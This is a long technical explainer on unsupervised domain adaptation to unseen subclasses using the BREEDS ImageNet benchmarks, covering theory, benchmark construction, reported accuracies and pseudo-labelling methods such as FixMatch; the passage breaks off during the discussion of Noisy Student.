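# Domain adaptation to unseen subclasses: the BREEDS benchmarks

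## Unseen subclasses and the aim of domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with models whose labelled training data differ from the data they are used on. In one form of the problem, the categories stay the same but the kinds of thing inside them change. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) builds a suite of image-classification tests for this case from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one test, Living-17, a model sorts animals into 17 broad categories. The training photographs of apes show gibbons and orangutans, while the test photographs show gorillas and chimpanzees. The other categories are split the same way. For bears, the model is trained on sloth bears and American black bears and tested on polar bears and brown bears. For dogs, it is trained on bloodhounds and Pekinese and tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons.

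A category that the model has to predict, such as ape, is a *superclass*, and a finer ImageNet class inside it, such as gorilla, is a *subclass*. The *source* is the distribution with labelled training data, written $P_S$, and the *target* is the distribution on which the model is tested, written $P_T$. Both are distributions over pairs $(x, y)$ of an image and its superclass. In Living-17 the source and the target share all 17 superclasses and have no subclass in common, a situation called *subclass shift* from here on. What changes is the make-up of each superclass. For apes, in roughly equal parts,

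$$p_S(x \mid \text{ape}) = \tfrac12\, p(x \mid \text{gibbon}) + \tfrac12\, p(x \mid \text{orangutan}),$$

$$p_T(x \mid \text{ape}) = \tfrac12\, p(x \mid \text{gorilla}) + \tfrac12\, p(x \mid \text{chimpanzee}).$$

A classifier $f$ gives every superclass a score and predicts the one with the highest. Its target accuracy is the probability that this prediction is right for an image from the target:

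$$A(f, P_T) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim P_T}\big[\arg\max_k f_k(x) = y\big].$$

The classifier earns nothing for telling a gorilla from a chimpanzee. It only has to answer "ape" to both.

*Standard training* minimises the average loss on the labelled source images, $\frac1n \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$, where the loss $\ell$ grows as the prediction gets worse. Papers also call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or source-only training, and it does not use any target data. In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, the learner also has a pool of unlabelled target images. For Living-17, that pool contains photographs of gorillas and chimpanzees mixed with photographs of the new subclasses of bear, dog, crab and so on.

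### Why a fixed labelling rule gives no guarantee

Much of the theory of domain adaptation assumes covariate shift, which means that the images may change between source and target but the correct label for any given image does not, so that $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$. This assumption seems to suit unseen subclasses, since a photograph of a gorilla shows an ape in either dataset.

The assumption is useful when the source covers the target, meaning that every image that can appear in the target can also appear in the source. The learner can then weight each source example by $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, so that images common in the target count for more, and the weighted source error becomes a consistent estimate of the target error. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that this method does not apply when the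 source fails to cover the target. In Living-17, the source covers none of the target. No photograph of a gibbon or an orangutan is a photograph of a gorilla, for example. Therefore $p_T(x)$ is zero for every source image, every weight is zero, and the weighted error is zero for every classifier.

The covariate shift assumption also rules nothing out here, because it constrains labels only on images that both distributions can produce, and no such images exist. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) note in *Connect, Not Collapse* that covariate shift therefore holds trivially. It would hold even if every gorilla and chimpanzee in the target were labeled a bear.

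Suppose the correct label for gorillas and chimpanzees is "ape" in one world and "bear" in another. The labelled source images and the unlabelled target images are the same in both worlds. Any learning algorithm therefore returns the same classifier in both, and that classifier can label each gorilla or chimpanzee image correctly in at most one of them. Its error rates on these images in the two worlds add up to at least 100%, so in at least one world it gets at least half of them wrong. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would also be identical in both worlds.

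Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this argument into theorems for problems with two labels. They considered two further conditions that might make adaptation possible. One is that the unlabelled source and target distributions are close, as measured by the regions on which two classifiers of the permitted kind can disagree. The other is that a single classifier of that kind has low error on both source and target. They proved that covariate shift combined with only one of these conditions is not enough. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a case that satisfies either pair of assumptions but where the algorithm's target error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

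One of their examples uses evenly spaced points on a line, alternating between source and target. Every source point is labeled 0 and every target point 1. The only classifiers allowed are thresholds, which assign 1 to points left of a cut and 0 to points right of it. As the spacing shrinks, the two distributions become almost impossible to tell apart using thresholds, and covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both. Yet a threshold that fits the source perfectly gets nearly every target point wrong.

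When source and target are close and a good joint classifier exists, standard training is already enough. Living-17 probably has a good joint classifier, since a network with labels for all four kinds of ape could presumably learn them all, but a learner without target labels cannot check this. It can estimate closeness from unlabelled images, and might try to create it by choosing features that make source and target look the same. Johansson and colleagues give a small example of how this can fail. Their source data fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of a square, their target data fill the other two quarters, and the correct label depends only on height. In the source, height and horizontal position are tied together, so a rule based on either one fits perfectly. Each feature taken alone also has exactly the same distribution in source and target. But in the target, the rule based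 on height is always right and the rule based on horizontal position is always wrong.

These are worst cases, and real photographs of animals are not chosen to make adaptation fail. A gorilla looks more like an orangutan than like a crab, and nobody labels gorillas as bears. The theorems show that adaptation can succeed only if such resemblances exist and the method picks up the relevant ones, because the fixed labelling rule does not help. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) write in *RLSbench* that the problem is "underspecified" without further assumptions and that no method is universally applicable. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular method suits the resemblances among ImageNet animals.

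### Four problems that resemble subclass shift

Much of the literature treats subclass shift as a kind of "subpopulation shift", a term that also covers changes in how common the subclasses are. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vehicle class that is half cars and half motorcycles in the source, and one-tenth cars and nine-tenths motorcycles in the target. In that case the learner has labelled motorcycles and can give them more weight, but under subclass shift it has no labelled examples of the target subclasses.

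This difference affects how well training methods work. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, judging each by its accuracy on the group it served worst. Rebalancing the data used to fit the final classifier raised that accuracy over standard training by 8.1 points on datasets with misleading correlations and 11.9 points on datasets with rare classes. It lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on datasets whose test groups were missing from training, a category in which the paper includes Living-17. That loss is an average, and results varied. On Living-17 itself, the best of the 20 algorithms raised accuracy on the worst superclass from 27.7% to 33.1%. A change in how common the *superclasses* are, which this report calls label-proportion shift, is a separate complication that the original Living-17 does not have.

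*Style shift* changes how objects are rendered but not which kinds of object appear. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a model learns clocks and butterflies from sketches and then has to recognise them in photographs. Under subclass shift, the source and target pictures are ordinary photographs from the same collection, but the target pictures show new kinds of animal. Models seem to respond differently to the two shifts. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) corrupted photographs of familiar subclasses with noise, blur and similar damage until a standard network lost as much accuracy as it had on unfamiliar subclasses. On Living-17, the network's average confidence fell by 19.0 points on the damaged photographs and by 8.9 points on the unfamiliar animals. Image damage is only a rough stand-in for a change of style, but the comparison shows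 that a network can fail on a new subclass while its confidence falls relatively little.

In zero-shot learning, the model has to recognise classes for which it has no training images, usually with the help of a description or another representation of what the class name means. The correct label for a photograph of a gorilla would be "gorilla", which no training image has as its label. In Living-17 the correct label is "ape", which is one of the labels the model was trained on, and the model gets no description of gorillas.

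Target data may also contain things that belong to none of the known categories. If the Living-17 target included photographs of elephants, all 17 labels would be wrong, and a system should decline to classify them. Researchers have built detectors for such inputs, but Su and colleagues tried three standard detection scores on unseen subclasses and found that the scores flagged these subclasses only weakly. Even a perfect detector would solve a different problem, because an unseen subclass such as the gorilla has a correct label in Living-17, and a system that refuses to classify it has failed.

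### Three ways of using unlabelled target images

The experiments on the BREEDS benchmarks compare standard training with three families of methods. *Feature alignment* trains a network to classify source images while preventing a second classifier from using the network's features to tell source images from target images. A decision rule that works on the source features should then also work on similar target features. The standard version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). *Pseudo-labelling*, also called self-training, uses a model trained on the source to predict superclasses for the unlabelled target images, then trains it further on those predictions as if they were true labels. If the model already classifies some chimpanzees as apes, training on those images can help it classify similar chimpanzees. *Contrastive pretraining* learns features without labels by bringing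 together the features of altered views of one image, such as different crops or recoloured copies, and pushing apart those of different images. The learner then fits a classifier on these features using the labelled source images.

Each family of methods fills the gap left by the non-overlap argument with a different assumption. Feature alignment assumes that when the two sets of features merge, those of the new apes will match those of the old apes and not the old bears. Pseudo-labelling assumes that the starting model is right often enough for its correct guesses to outweigh its mistakes. Contrastive pretraining depends on random alterations of the images, or *augmentations*, and assumes, for example, that a tight crop of a gorilla's fur has more in common with a crop of some source ape than with crops of other animals. None of these assumptions is safe in general, and a dataset that suits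 one may not suit another.

### Subclasses never seen, and subclasses seen without labels

To test how a model handles subclasses it has never seen, an experimenter has to keep every image of those subclasses away from the model until the test. Su and colleagues follow this rule in their main experiments, using none of these images for feature learning, classifier training or model selection. On Living-17, a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, correctly classified 89.2% of new photographs of familiar subclasses and 56.8% of photographs of unfamiliar ones. Random guessing among the 17 superclasses would give about 6%, so the network had learned a good deal about superclasses such as apes and bears that applies beyond its training examples, though it had also missed a lot.

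The size of the loss depends on the dataset. The five networks that Su and colleagues tested lost 29 to 37 points on Living-17, but only 7 to 13 on a collection of species photographs with 25 superclasses and 3,427 training species. Living-17 has two training subclasses per superclass, while the species collection averages well over a hundred. A wider range of examples may therefore help, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, and the networks still lost around 30 points on a third dataset with about 15 training subclasses per superclass.

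Unsupervised domain adaptation addresses the other question, which is what a model does once it has seen the new subclasses without labels. Unlabelled photographs of gorillas show the learner how gorillas vary, how they differ from the other new animals, and which of the labelled animals they resemble. There is theoretical reason to expect such unlabelled examples to help. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under strong assumptions the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, nearly all of those examples can be unlabelled target data, and the learner needs only the ordinary number of source labels.

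High accuracy after adaptation does not show how well a model will classify subclasses it has never seen. A model adapted to gorillas and chimpanzees, but not siamangs, may classify gorillas well because it has learned a broader concept of "ape" or because it has spread the label between similar images. To separate the two influences, an experimenter can run the same method with and without the target images. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, did this for the pretraining stage of a method that combines contrastive pretraining with pseudo-labelling. The combination beat pseudo-labelling from scratch even when pretraining used only source images. Adding the unlabelled target images to pretraining raised target accuracy by roughly five more points on average over eight datasets, four of them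 from BREEDS.

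## How BREEDS is built and how standard training does on it

ImageNet's thousand classes are entries in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning. "Gorilla" is somewhere below "ape", "ape" is somewhere below "mammal", and everything is below "entity". Santurkar and colleagues used this hierarchy to build a benchmark for subclass shift, treating the entries at one level as superclasses and dividing the ImageNet classes beneath each one between source and target. They found that the hierarchy needed a good deal of editing first, because it organizes word meanings rather than objects.

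### Editing WordNet by hand

Things with related meanings in WordNet do not always look alike. For example, umbrellas and roofs both fall under "covering". An entry's depth also does not show how specific it is, since the part of the hierarchy below "dog" is 25 times as large as the part below "cat". An entry can also have several parents, so two superclasses from the same level may share ImageNet classes. Huh, Agrawal and Efros had earlier formed superclasses by clustering WordNet automatically, and two of them, "covering" and "commodity", shared 49 ImageNet classes. These included bow ties, so a photograph of a bow tie had two correct labels.

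Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited the hierarchy by hand, following two rules. Categories should group things by appearance rather than function, and equally specific categories should be equally far from the top. They deleted abstract entries such as "covering" and gave the entries below them new parents. They also removed needless intermediate levels and added placeholder entries above categories that were too high. "Dog" ended up on the same level as "cat" and "flower". They dropped some ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere. In the finished hierarchy, each entry has exactly one parent, so superclasses from the same level cannot overlap.

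The rest is automatic. The experimenter chooses a depth in the hierarchy and an even number $N$ of subclasses per superclass, and can restrict the test to one part of the hierarchy, such as living things. Every entry at that depth becomes a superclass if it has at least $N$ ImageNet classes beneath it. For each superclass $y$, the program draws a set $C(y)$ of $N$ such classes at random and splits it at random into a source half $S(y)$ and a target half $T(y)$:

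$$C(y) = S(y) \cup T(y), \qquad S(y) \cap T(y) = \varnothing, \qquad |S(y)| = |T(y)| = N/2.$$

The four standard BREEDS tasks differ in depth, in $N$, and in the part of the hierarchy they cover.

| Task | Part of hierarchy and depth | Superclasses | Subclasses per superclass | Example of a split (source / target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | everything, level 3 | 13 | 20 | bird: king penguin, quail, kite and 7 more / albatross, goose, hen and 7 more |
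| Entity-30 | everything, level 4 | 30 | 8 | insect: lacewing, fly, grasshopper, sulphur butterfly / long-horned beetle, leafhopper, dung beetle, admiral |
| Living-17 | living things, level 5 | 17 | 4 | parrot: macaw, lorikeet / African grey, sulphur-crested cockatoo |
| Non-living-26 | non-living things, level 5 | 26 | 4 | hat: bearskin, bonnet / sombrero, cowboy hat |

A deeper level gives narrower superclasses. Entity-13 has a single superclass for mammals. Entity-30, one level down, separates carnivores, ungulates and primates. Living-17 separates apes from monkeys, and dogs from wolves and foxes.

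BREEDS keeps ImageNet's division of each class into training and validation photographs, so each task has training and test sets for both the source and the target. Yang and colleagues report 44,200 training photographs in the Living-17 source (1,300 for each of its 34 subclasses) and 1,700 photographs in the target test set (50 per subclass). The target training photographs can be used later, either with their labels to refit part of a network or without them for domain adaptation.

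All the photographs come from one collection, so source and target differ in their subclasses but hardly at all in how people gathered the pictures. When a benchmark compares two separately collected datasets, a network may fail on the second for reasons unrelated to the intended change.

### Can people see that the new subclasses belong?

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether people could see that the target subclasses belonged with the source subclasses, because otherwise researchers could learn little from a network's poor score. They hired workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and showed each one two unlabeled groups of 20 source photographs, each group from a different superclass. The worker then sorted 12 more photographs into those groups. These came from the target subclasses or, in a control version, were new photographs from the source subclasses. The researchers paired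 each superclass with three others chosen at random, and three workers did each task.

The workers were only slightly less accurate on the target photographs than on the source photographs. They did worse on the superclasses that Huh and colleagues had taken from WordNet, even when the new photographs came from familiar subclasses. The manual editing therefore seems to have produced more coherent categories. On the same two-way choices, DenseNet-121, the most accurate network in the study, was more accurate than the workers on source photographs but less accurate on target photographs.

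This comparison between people and networks is imperfect because the workers could use what they already knew. They never saw the word "ape", but somebody who sees 20 gibbons and orangutans next to 20 crabs will probably think of it, and most adults have seen pictures of gorillas. The workers' success shows that the categories make visual sense, but it doesn't measure how well people extend a category to animals they have never come across.

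The check is also weak at finding superclasses that are hard to tell apart. Non-living-26 treats boats and ships as different superclasses, with trimarans and catamarans among the boats and schooners and liners among the ships. A network has to choose among all 26 superclasses at once, but the check compared each one with only three others, so it probably never compared boats with ships.

### Swimsuits among the shoes

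Manual editing left some odd placements in the published lists. In Entity-30, the source half of "footwear" is clogs, loafers, running shoes and maillots. A maillot is a one-piece swimsuit, but the word can also mean dancers' tights, which may explain the placement. The target half is sandals, cowboy boots, Christmas stockings and knee pads. Entity-13 lists a class named "maillot" as an accessory, but bikinis and swimming trunks as garments. The target half of "fruit" in Entity-30 is buckeyes, corn, ears and acorns, while cucumbers and zucchini, which are botanically fruits, are listed as vegetables. Non-living-26 has a superclass for squash, which is a plant.

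An oddly placed subclass causes a different problem in the source than in the target. A network that learns to call maillots footwear may also call swimming trunks footwear, though they are a target subclass of "garment". Knee pads are a target subclass of footwear, and nothing a network learns from clogs and running shoes would lead it to that answer. It could memorise the convention if it were trained on labelled knee pads, but without them it would have to guess.

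These cases cannot explain much of the accuracy that networks lose on BREEDS. Entity-30 has 120 target subclasses, so getting every knee pad wrong lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. A loss of 30 or 40 points would require dozens of subclasses that networks always get wrong. Vague boundaries between whole superclasses, such as boats and ships, could reduce accuracy more. In Non-living-26, for instance, ambulances and police vans count as cars, and recreational vehicles count as buses.

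A separate problem is that source and target subclasses with different names may show much the same thing. Non-living-26 has laptops in the source and notebooks in the target. Entity-13 has corn in the source and ears, which are mostly ears of corn, in the target. In Living-17, the source salamanders include efts, which are young newts, and the target salamanders include common newts.

ImageNet's labels add to this uncertainty. The people who checked them saw each picture with one proposed label and confirmed or rejected it, so they could easily accept a label when a closely related one fitted better. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong labels, overlapping or ambiguous class definitions and duplicate images among the dataset's faults. Kisel and Volkov's group, the Visual Recognition Group at the Czech Technical University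 in Prague, is relabelling ImageNet. In one example on its project page, the candidate labels include timber wolf, white wolf, red wolf and coyote, and only "timber wolf" is ticked. These four labels are the subclasses of "wolf" in Living-17, with coyotes and red wolves in the source and white wolves and timber wolves in the target.

Labelling mistakes can leak target subclasses into the source data. If red wolves are in the source and timber wolves are in the target, a photograph of a timber wolf labelled "red wolf" still has the correct superclass, but it puts a target subclass into the labelled source data. A duplicate photograph filed under both names would do the same. Such leaks make the target easier, so networks may lose slightly more accuracy on truly unseen subclasses than BREEDS indicates. Mistakes that cross superclasses, such as a wolf labelled as a dog, can lower the scores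 on both source and target.

### How much accuracy standard training loses

Santurkar and colleagues trained six kinds of network on the source photographs, from the early AlexNet to DenseNet-121. They trained for 300 epochs on the two Entity tasks and 450 on the other two. The scores below are for ResNet-50, in per cent. The last column gives target accuracy after the researchers retrained only the final layer on labelled target photographs.

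| Task | Source | Target | Target after last-layer retraining | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 | 7.7 |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 | 3.3 |
| Living-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 | 5.9 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 | 3.8 |

The network lost 29 points on Entity-13, 34 on Living-17, 38 on Entity-30 and 46 on Non-living-26. The Living-17 score is close to the 56.8% that Su and colleagues later measured for the same type of network. The Living-17 target score is based on only 1,700 test photographs, which gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 points either way, so small differences between methods on this task could be due to chance.

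Entity-13 has ten source subclasses per superclass and loses the least accuracy, while Non-living-26 has two and loses the most. The similarity between source and target subclasses must also matter, because Living-17 has only two source subclasses per superclass and loses less than Entity-30, which has four. In Entity-13, three of the ten source mammals and six of the ten target mammals are dogs, so a network that has to classify a pug as a mammal has already learned that Samoyeds and Irish wolfhounds are mammals. In Non-living-26, the source subclasses of "timepiece" are digital watches and stopwatches, which resemble the parking meters in the target half less closely than these dogs resemble each other.

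Networks with higher source accuracy generally kept a larger share of that accuracy on the target. But making a network bigger did not reliably help. On Living-17, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers reached target accuracies of 58.2%, 59.7% and 58.2%.

The drop in accuracy also varied between superclasses within each task. A network did about equally well on all superclasses in source photographs, but on target photographs it kept most of its accuracy for some superclasses and lost a great deal for others. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that some superclasses may be broader than others, or that networks may be more sensitive to a change of subclass in some categories.

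### Refitting the last layer

An image network such as ResNet-50 can be thought of as two parts. All the layers except the last turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features. The last layer gives each superclass $k$ a score by taking a weighted sum of these features:

$$f_k(x) = w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k.$$

A network can fail on gorillas because the features do not separate them from bears and monkeys, or because the features do separate them and the weights make poor use of this. To find out which was the case, Santurkar and colleagues kept $\phi$ as the network had learned it from the source and refitted only the weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$. They did this with labelled target training photographs $(x_j, y_j)$, minimising

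$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(W\phi(x_j) + b,\; y_j\big),$$

where $W$ contains all the weights and $b$ all the offsets.

On Living-17, this raised target accuracy from 58.2% to 86.0%, closing 81% of the gap to source accuracy. It closed 75% of the gap on Non-living-26, 69% on Entity-30 and 58% on Entity-13. The features therefore already contained much of the information needed to classify the new subclasses, but the classifier learned from the source used it poorly.

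For example, suppose one feature responds to reddish hair and another to a flat face with forward-facing eyes. Both help to recognise orangutans, but the last layer might give most of the weight to hair. A gorilla then gets a low score for "ape", even though the face feature responds to it strongly. Refitting the last layer shifts weight to the face feature without needing to change the features themselves.

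The features still lacked some information. Networks trained from start to finish on labelled target photographs scored higher than networks with only a refitted last layer. The refitted scores are also slightly too high, because the researchers tried 13 learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and kept the one with the best test accuracy.

The refitted classifier only has to recognise gorillas and chimpanzees, so its success does not show that the network had learned a general concept of apes and merely failed to apply it. It may use features that gibbons and orangutans lack, such as black fur on a heavy body, which the network could have learned from American black bears. A single last layer that recognised all four kinds of ape would be better evidence of a shared concept. The refitted classifier can also learn arbitrary conventions from its labels, such as that knee pads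 are footwear, which may explain some of the recovery on the other tasks.

Last-layer retraining is not unsupervised domain adaptation, because it needs target labels, but it does show that adaptation could improve accuracy. A learner with unlabelled target photographs could recover many of the 28 points on Living-17 if it could infer the new boundaries between superclasses from the photographs alone. Such a learner may also change the features, so 86.0% is a useful reference point but not an upper limit.

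### Easier and harder splits

Every score so far comes from a random split. With four subclasses per superclass, there are six ways to choose which two go into the source. Living-17, for example, could have had gibbons and gorillas in the source and orangutans and chimpanzees in the target. Across all superclasses, these choices combine into a very large number of possible splits, and the published task uses one of them.

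Santurkar and colleagues also built splits of Entity-13 and Entity-30 designed to be easier or harder than random ones. An easy split divides classes with the same parent in the edited hierarchy between the source and target halves. A hard split puts the halves as far apart in the hierarchy as possible. For mammals, an easy split would put some dogs on each side, and a hard split would keep all the dogs on one side.

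Source accuracy was similar across the splits, but target accuracy varied a great deal and was lowest for the hard splits. After last-layer retraining, target accuracy was similar for all the splits. This suggests that the features separated the new subclasses about as well in the hard splits as in the others, even though the new subclasses were less similar to the old ones. The extra loss in the hard splits came mainly from the original last-layer weights, which worked less well on less similar subclasses.

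The drop in accuracy on unseen subclasses of mammal thus depends on which mammals are unseen, so no single number can summarize it. Studies are comparable only if they use the same split. *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, the guide to the authors' software library robustness, offers random, easy and hard splits as settings, along with the four standard tasks. One line in the guide's sample code mistakenly loads the source images a second time instead of the target images. Anyone who copied it would test a network on familiar subclasses and find no drop in accuracy.

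### Training changes that use no target images

Several training methods make networks less sensitive to small changes in an image, and Santurkar and colleagues tested whether they also help with new subclasses. The methods use no target images. They make some features unreliable during training, so the network has to depend on others, which might carry over better from gibbons to gorillas.

*Adversarial training* looks for the small change $\delta$ to each training image that raises the loss most, and trains the network on the changed image:

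$$\min_\theta \; \frac1n \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of numbers the network learns, and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of the change. *Erase noise* blanks out a random rectangle in about half of the training images, covering 2% to 33% of the picture. *Gaussian noise* adds random variation to every pixel. *Stylised* training replaces each photograph's texture with that of a painting but keeps the outlines, so the network has to rely more on shape. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on Living-17, in per cent.

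| Training | Source | Target | Target after last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0 | 58.2 | 83.4 |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 90.4 | 55.8 | 83.0 |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 1.0$ | 88.6 | 53.9 | 80.9 |
| Erase noise | 93.1 | 59.6 | 85.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.1 | 46.2 | 77.3 |
| Stylised images | 79.2 | 44.0 | 72.7 |

Erase noise was the only method that raised target accuracy, by 1.4 points, which is less than the margin of error. It did the same for ResNet-34, but lowered that network's target accuracy on Entity-13 and Entity-30. No method improved target accuracy by more than 1.4 points on any task or network in the paper's tables.

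Santurkar and colleagues judge the methods mainly by relative accuracy, which is target accuracy divided by source accuracy, because a method may also make the network worse on familiar subclasses. By this measure, they find small benefits from erase noise and adversarial training, which they describe as much smaller than the gains such methods bring on corrupted images. Adversarial training helped slightly on some tasks, but on Living-17 it lowered ResNet-18's relative accuracy from 63% to 62% at the weaker setting and 61% at the stronger.

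They also report that adversarial training gave features that worked better after last-layer retraining, but the evidence depends on the network. With the weaker setting, target accuracy after retraining was 0.8 to 2.3 points higher than with standard training on all four tasks for ResNet-50, and lower on all four for ResNet-18. A larger network may be needed to benefit, but the differences are small enough that this is a guess.

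Training on stylised images had the clearest effect, lowering target accuracy by 14 points. Retraining the last layer did not make up the difference, so the features themselves were worse. Santurkar and colleagues take this as a sign that texture may be important for these tasks. That is plausible for animals, since fur, scales and feathers help identify them. But accuracy on familiar subclasses also fell, by 13 points. The network was trained on painted-looking images and tested on ordinary photographs, which could have lowered both scores whatever role texture plays in recognising new animals.

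### Seventeen training algorithms on Living-17

The comparison by Yang and colleagues covers a wider range of algorithms, most of them designed for data in which some groups are rare or some features are misleading. Their term for subclass shift is *attribute generalisation*. They describe an image $x$ by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the label, and its attributes $a$, which do not. The probability of label $y$ then splits into three factors:

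$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The first factor measures how strongly the core features indicate the label. The second captures the effect of a misleading attribute, such as a background that usually appears with one label in the training data. The last is how common the label is. In attribute generalisation, some attributes have zero probability in training but positive probability in the test, so there are no training examples with those attributes to reweight.

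This description fits a new background better than a new kind of ape. It assumes that the core features stay the same between training and test while the attributes change. But the network has to discover which features gibbons and gorillas share, and a gorilla is not a standard ape with a gorilla attribute added. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attribute is difficult to define for Living-17.

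The 27.7% and 33.1% given earlier as accuracy on the worst superclass come from the Living-17 column in their table of worst-group results, but the detailed results show that they are averages over all 17 superclasses. On the worst superclass, standard training scored 5.7%, about the same as random guessing, and the best algorithm scored 9.3%.

The column covers 17 of the 20 algorithms, because the other three need labels for the groups within each superclass. Of the 16 alternatives to standard training, eight had higher average accuracy, three had the same and five had lower. The selection below shows the range.

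| Algorithm | What it changes | Average accuracy (%) | Worst superclass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | nothing | 27.7 | 5.7 |
| ReWeight | gives rare superclasses more weight | 27.7 | 5.7 |
| ReSample | draws images from rare superclasses more often | 31.4 | 6.7 |
| Mixup | trains on blends of two images and their labels | 29.8 | 8.7 |
| GroupDRO | gives superclasses with high error more weight | 31.1 | 6.0 |
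| ReWeightCRT | refits the last layer with rare superclasses weighted up | 33.1 | 9.3 |
| LDAM | demands a wider margin for rare superclasses | 24.3 | 4.0 |

All 17 superclasses in Living-17 have the same number of training photographs, so ReWeight gives every photograph the same weight. This makes it identical to standard training, and its scores match exactly. ReSample should also make almost no difference here, because it only changes how the program draws photographs at random, yet it scored 3.7 points higher. The gap probably comes from the search for good settings, in which Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations for each algorithm and ran the best one three times. Since two nearly equivalent procedures can end up 3.7 points apart, the best algorithm's lead of 5.4 points is weak evidence that its method helps. The reweighting in ReWeightCRT cannot help on this dataset, though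 its two-stage training may.

The refitting in ReWeightCRT also differs from the last-layer retraining that produced large gains on BREEDS for Santurkar and colleagues, which used labelled photographs of the new subclasses. ReWeightCRT uses source photographs, so the new weights still have to suit gibbons and orangutans, and the data give no basis for adjusting them to gorillas.

The low starting point is harder to interpret. With ResNet-50, standard training reached 58.2% on Living-17 in one study and 27.7% in Yang and colleagues' study. Yang and colleagues trained this network from scratch, whereas for their other image datasets they started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains the Living-17 target subclasses. They trained for 30,000 steps, or roughly 50 to 100 passes through the data, compared with 450 passes in the other study. They also used learning rates of at most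 0.01, compared with an initial 0.1, and prepared each image with a fixed resize and central crop, so the network was trained on the same view of a photograph every time. Any of these choices could have lowered accuracy, and together they may account for the 30-point difference. That difference is more than five times the largest gain from any of the 16 alternatives to standard training.

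## Pseudo-labelling and the spread of labels to new subclasses

Retraining the last layer on labelled target data raised ResNet-50's accuracy on Living-17 by 28 points. Pseudo-labelling is meant to achieve some of that gain without target labels, by training the model on its own predictions for the target images. After standard training, about 42% of these predictions are wrong.

### FixMatch

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) introduced a form of pseudo-labelling for semi-supervised learning, in which the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same distribution. Researchers later applied the method to BREEDS.

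Given an unlabelled photograph of a gorilla, FixMatch first makes a weakly altered view by flipping the photograph left to right half the time and shifting it by up to an eighth of its width or height. The network gives each superclass a probability for this view. If the highest probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.95, that superclass becomes the pseudo-label. FixMatch then trains the network to predict the pseudo-label from a strongly altered view of the same photograph, with heavy distortions and a blanked-out patch. If no probability reaches the threshold, FixMatch skips the photograph for that training step.

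Write $\alpha(u)$ for the weak view of an image $u$, $\mathcal{A}(u)$ for the strong view, and $p_k$ for the probability of superclass $k$. The loss on $m$ unlabelled images is

$$\ell_u = \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_k p_k(\alpha(u_j)) \ge \tau\Big] \cdot \Big(-\log p_{\hat y_j}(\mathcal{A}(u_j))\Big), \qquad \hat y_j = \arg\max_k p_k(\alpha(u_j)).$$

The bracket equals 1 for images that pass the threshold and 0 for the rest. FixMatch minimises $\ell_s + \lambda \ell_u$, where $\ell_s$ is the usual loss on the labelled images and $\lambda$ weights the loss on the unlabelled ones.

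Suppose the network gives "ape" a probability of 0.97 on the weak view and 0.40 on the strong view. The loss is $-\log 0.40 \approx 0.92$, and training raises the second probability. If FixMatch used the weak view both times, the loss would be only $-\log 0.97 \approx 0.03$, so the network would learn almost nothing. The strong view might show only part of a dark face in odd colours, and it may resemble other gorilla photographs that the network has not yet classified confidently. Once the network classifies this view as an ape, some of those photographs may also pass the confidence threshold, which spreads the label to them.

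The separate views matter a great deal in semi-supervised learning. Sohn and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using 250 labelled images. Plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 49.8%, compared with 5.1% for FixMatch.

Few predictions pass the confidence threshold early in training, and more pass as the network grows more confident. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this gives the network an easy-to-hard curriculum without any extra design. But the network may be confidently wrong about a new subclass, and the threshold doesn't filter out confident errors.

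### Noisy Student and SENTRY

FixMatch takes its pseudo-labels from the network it is training, so they can change at every step. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, use two networks instead. They train a "teacher" on labelled images, then use it to label undistorted images. A "student" at least as large as the teacher learns from both sets of labels, with its input randomly distorted and parts of its network randomly disabled. The student then becomes the next teacher, and the process repeats.

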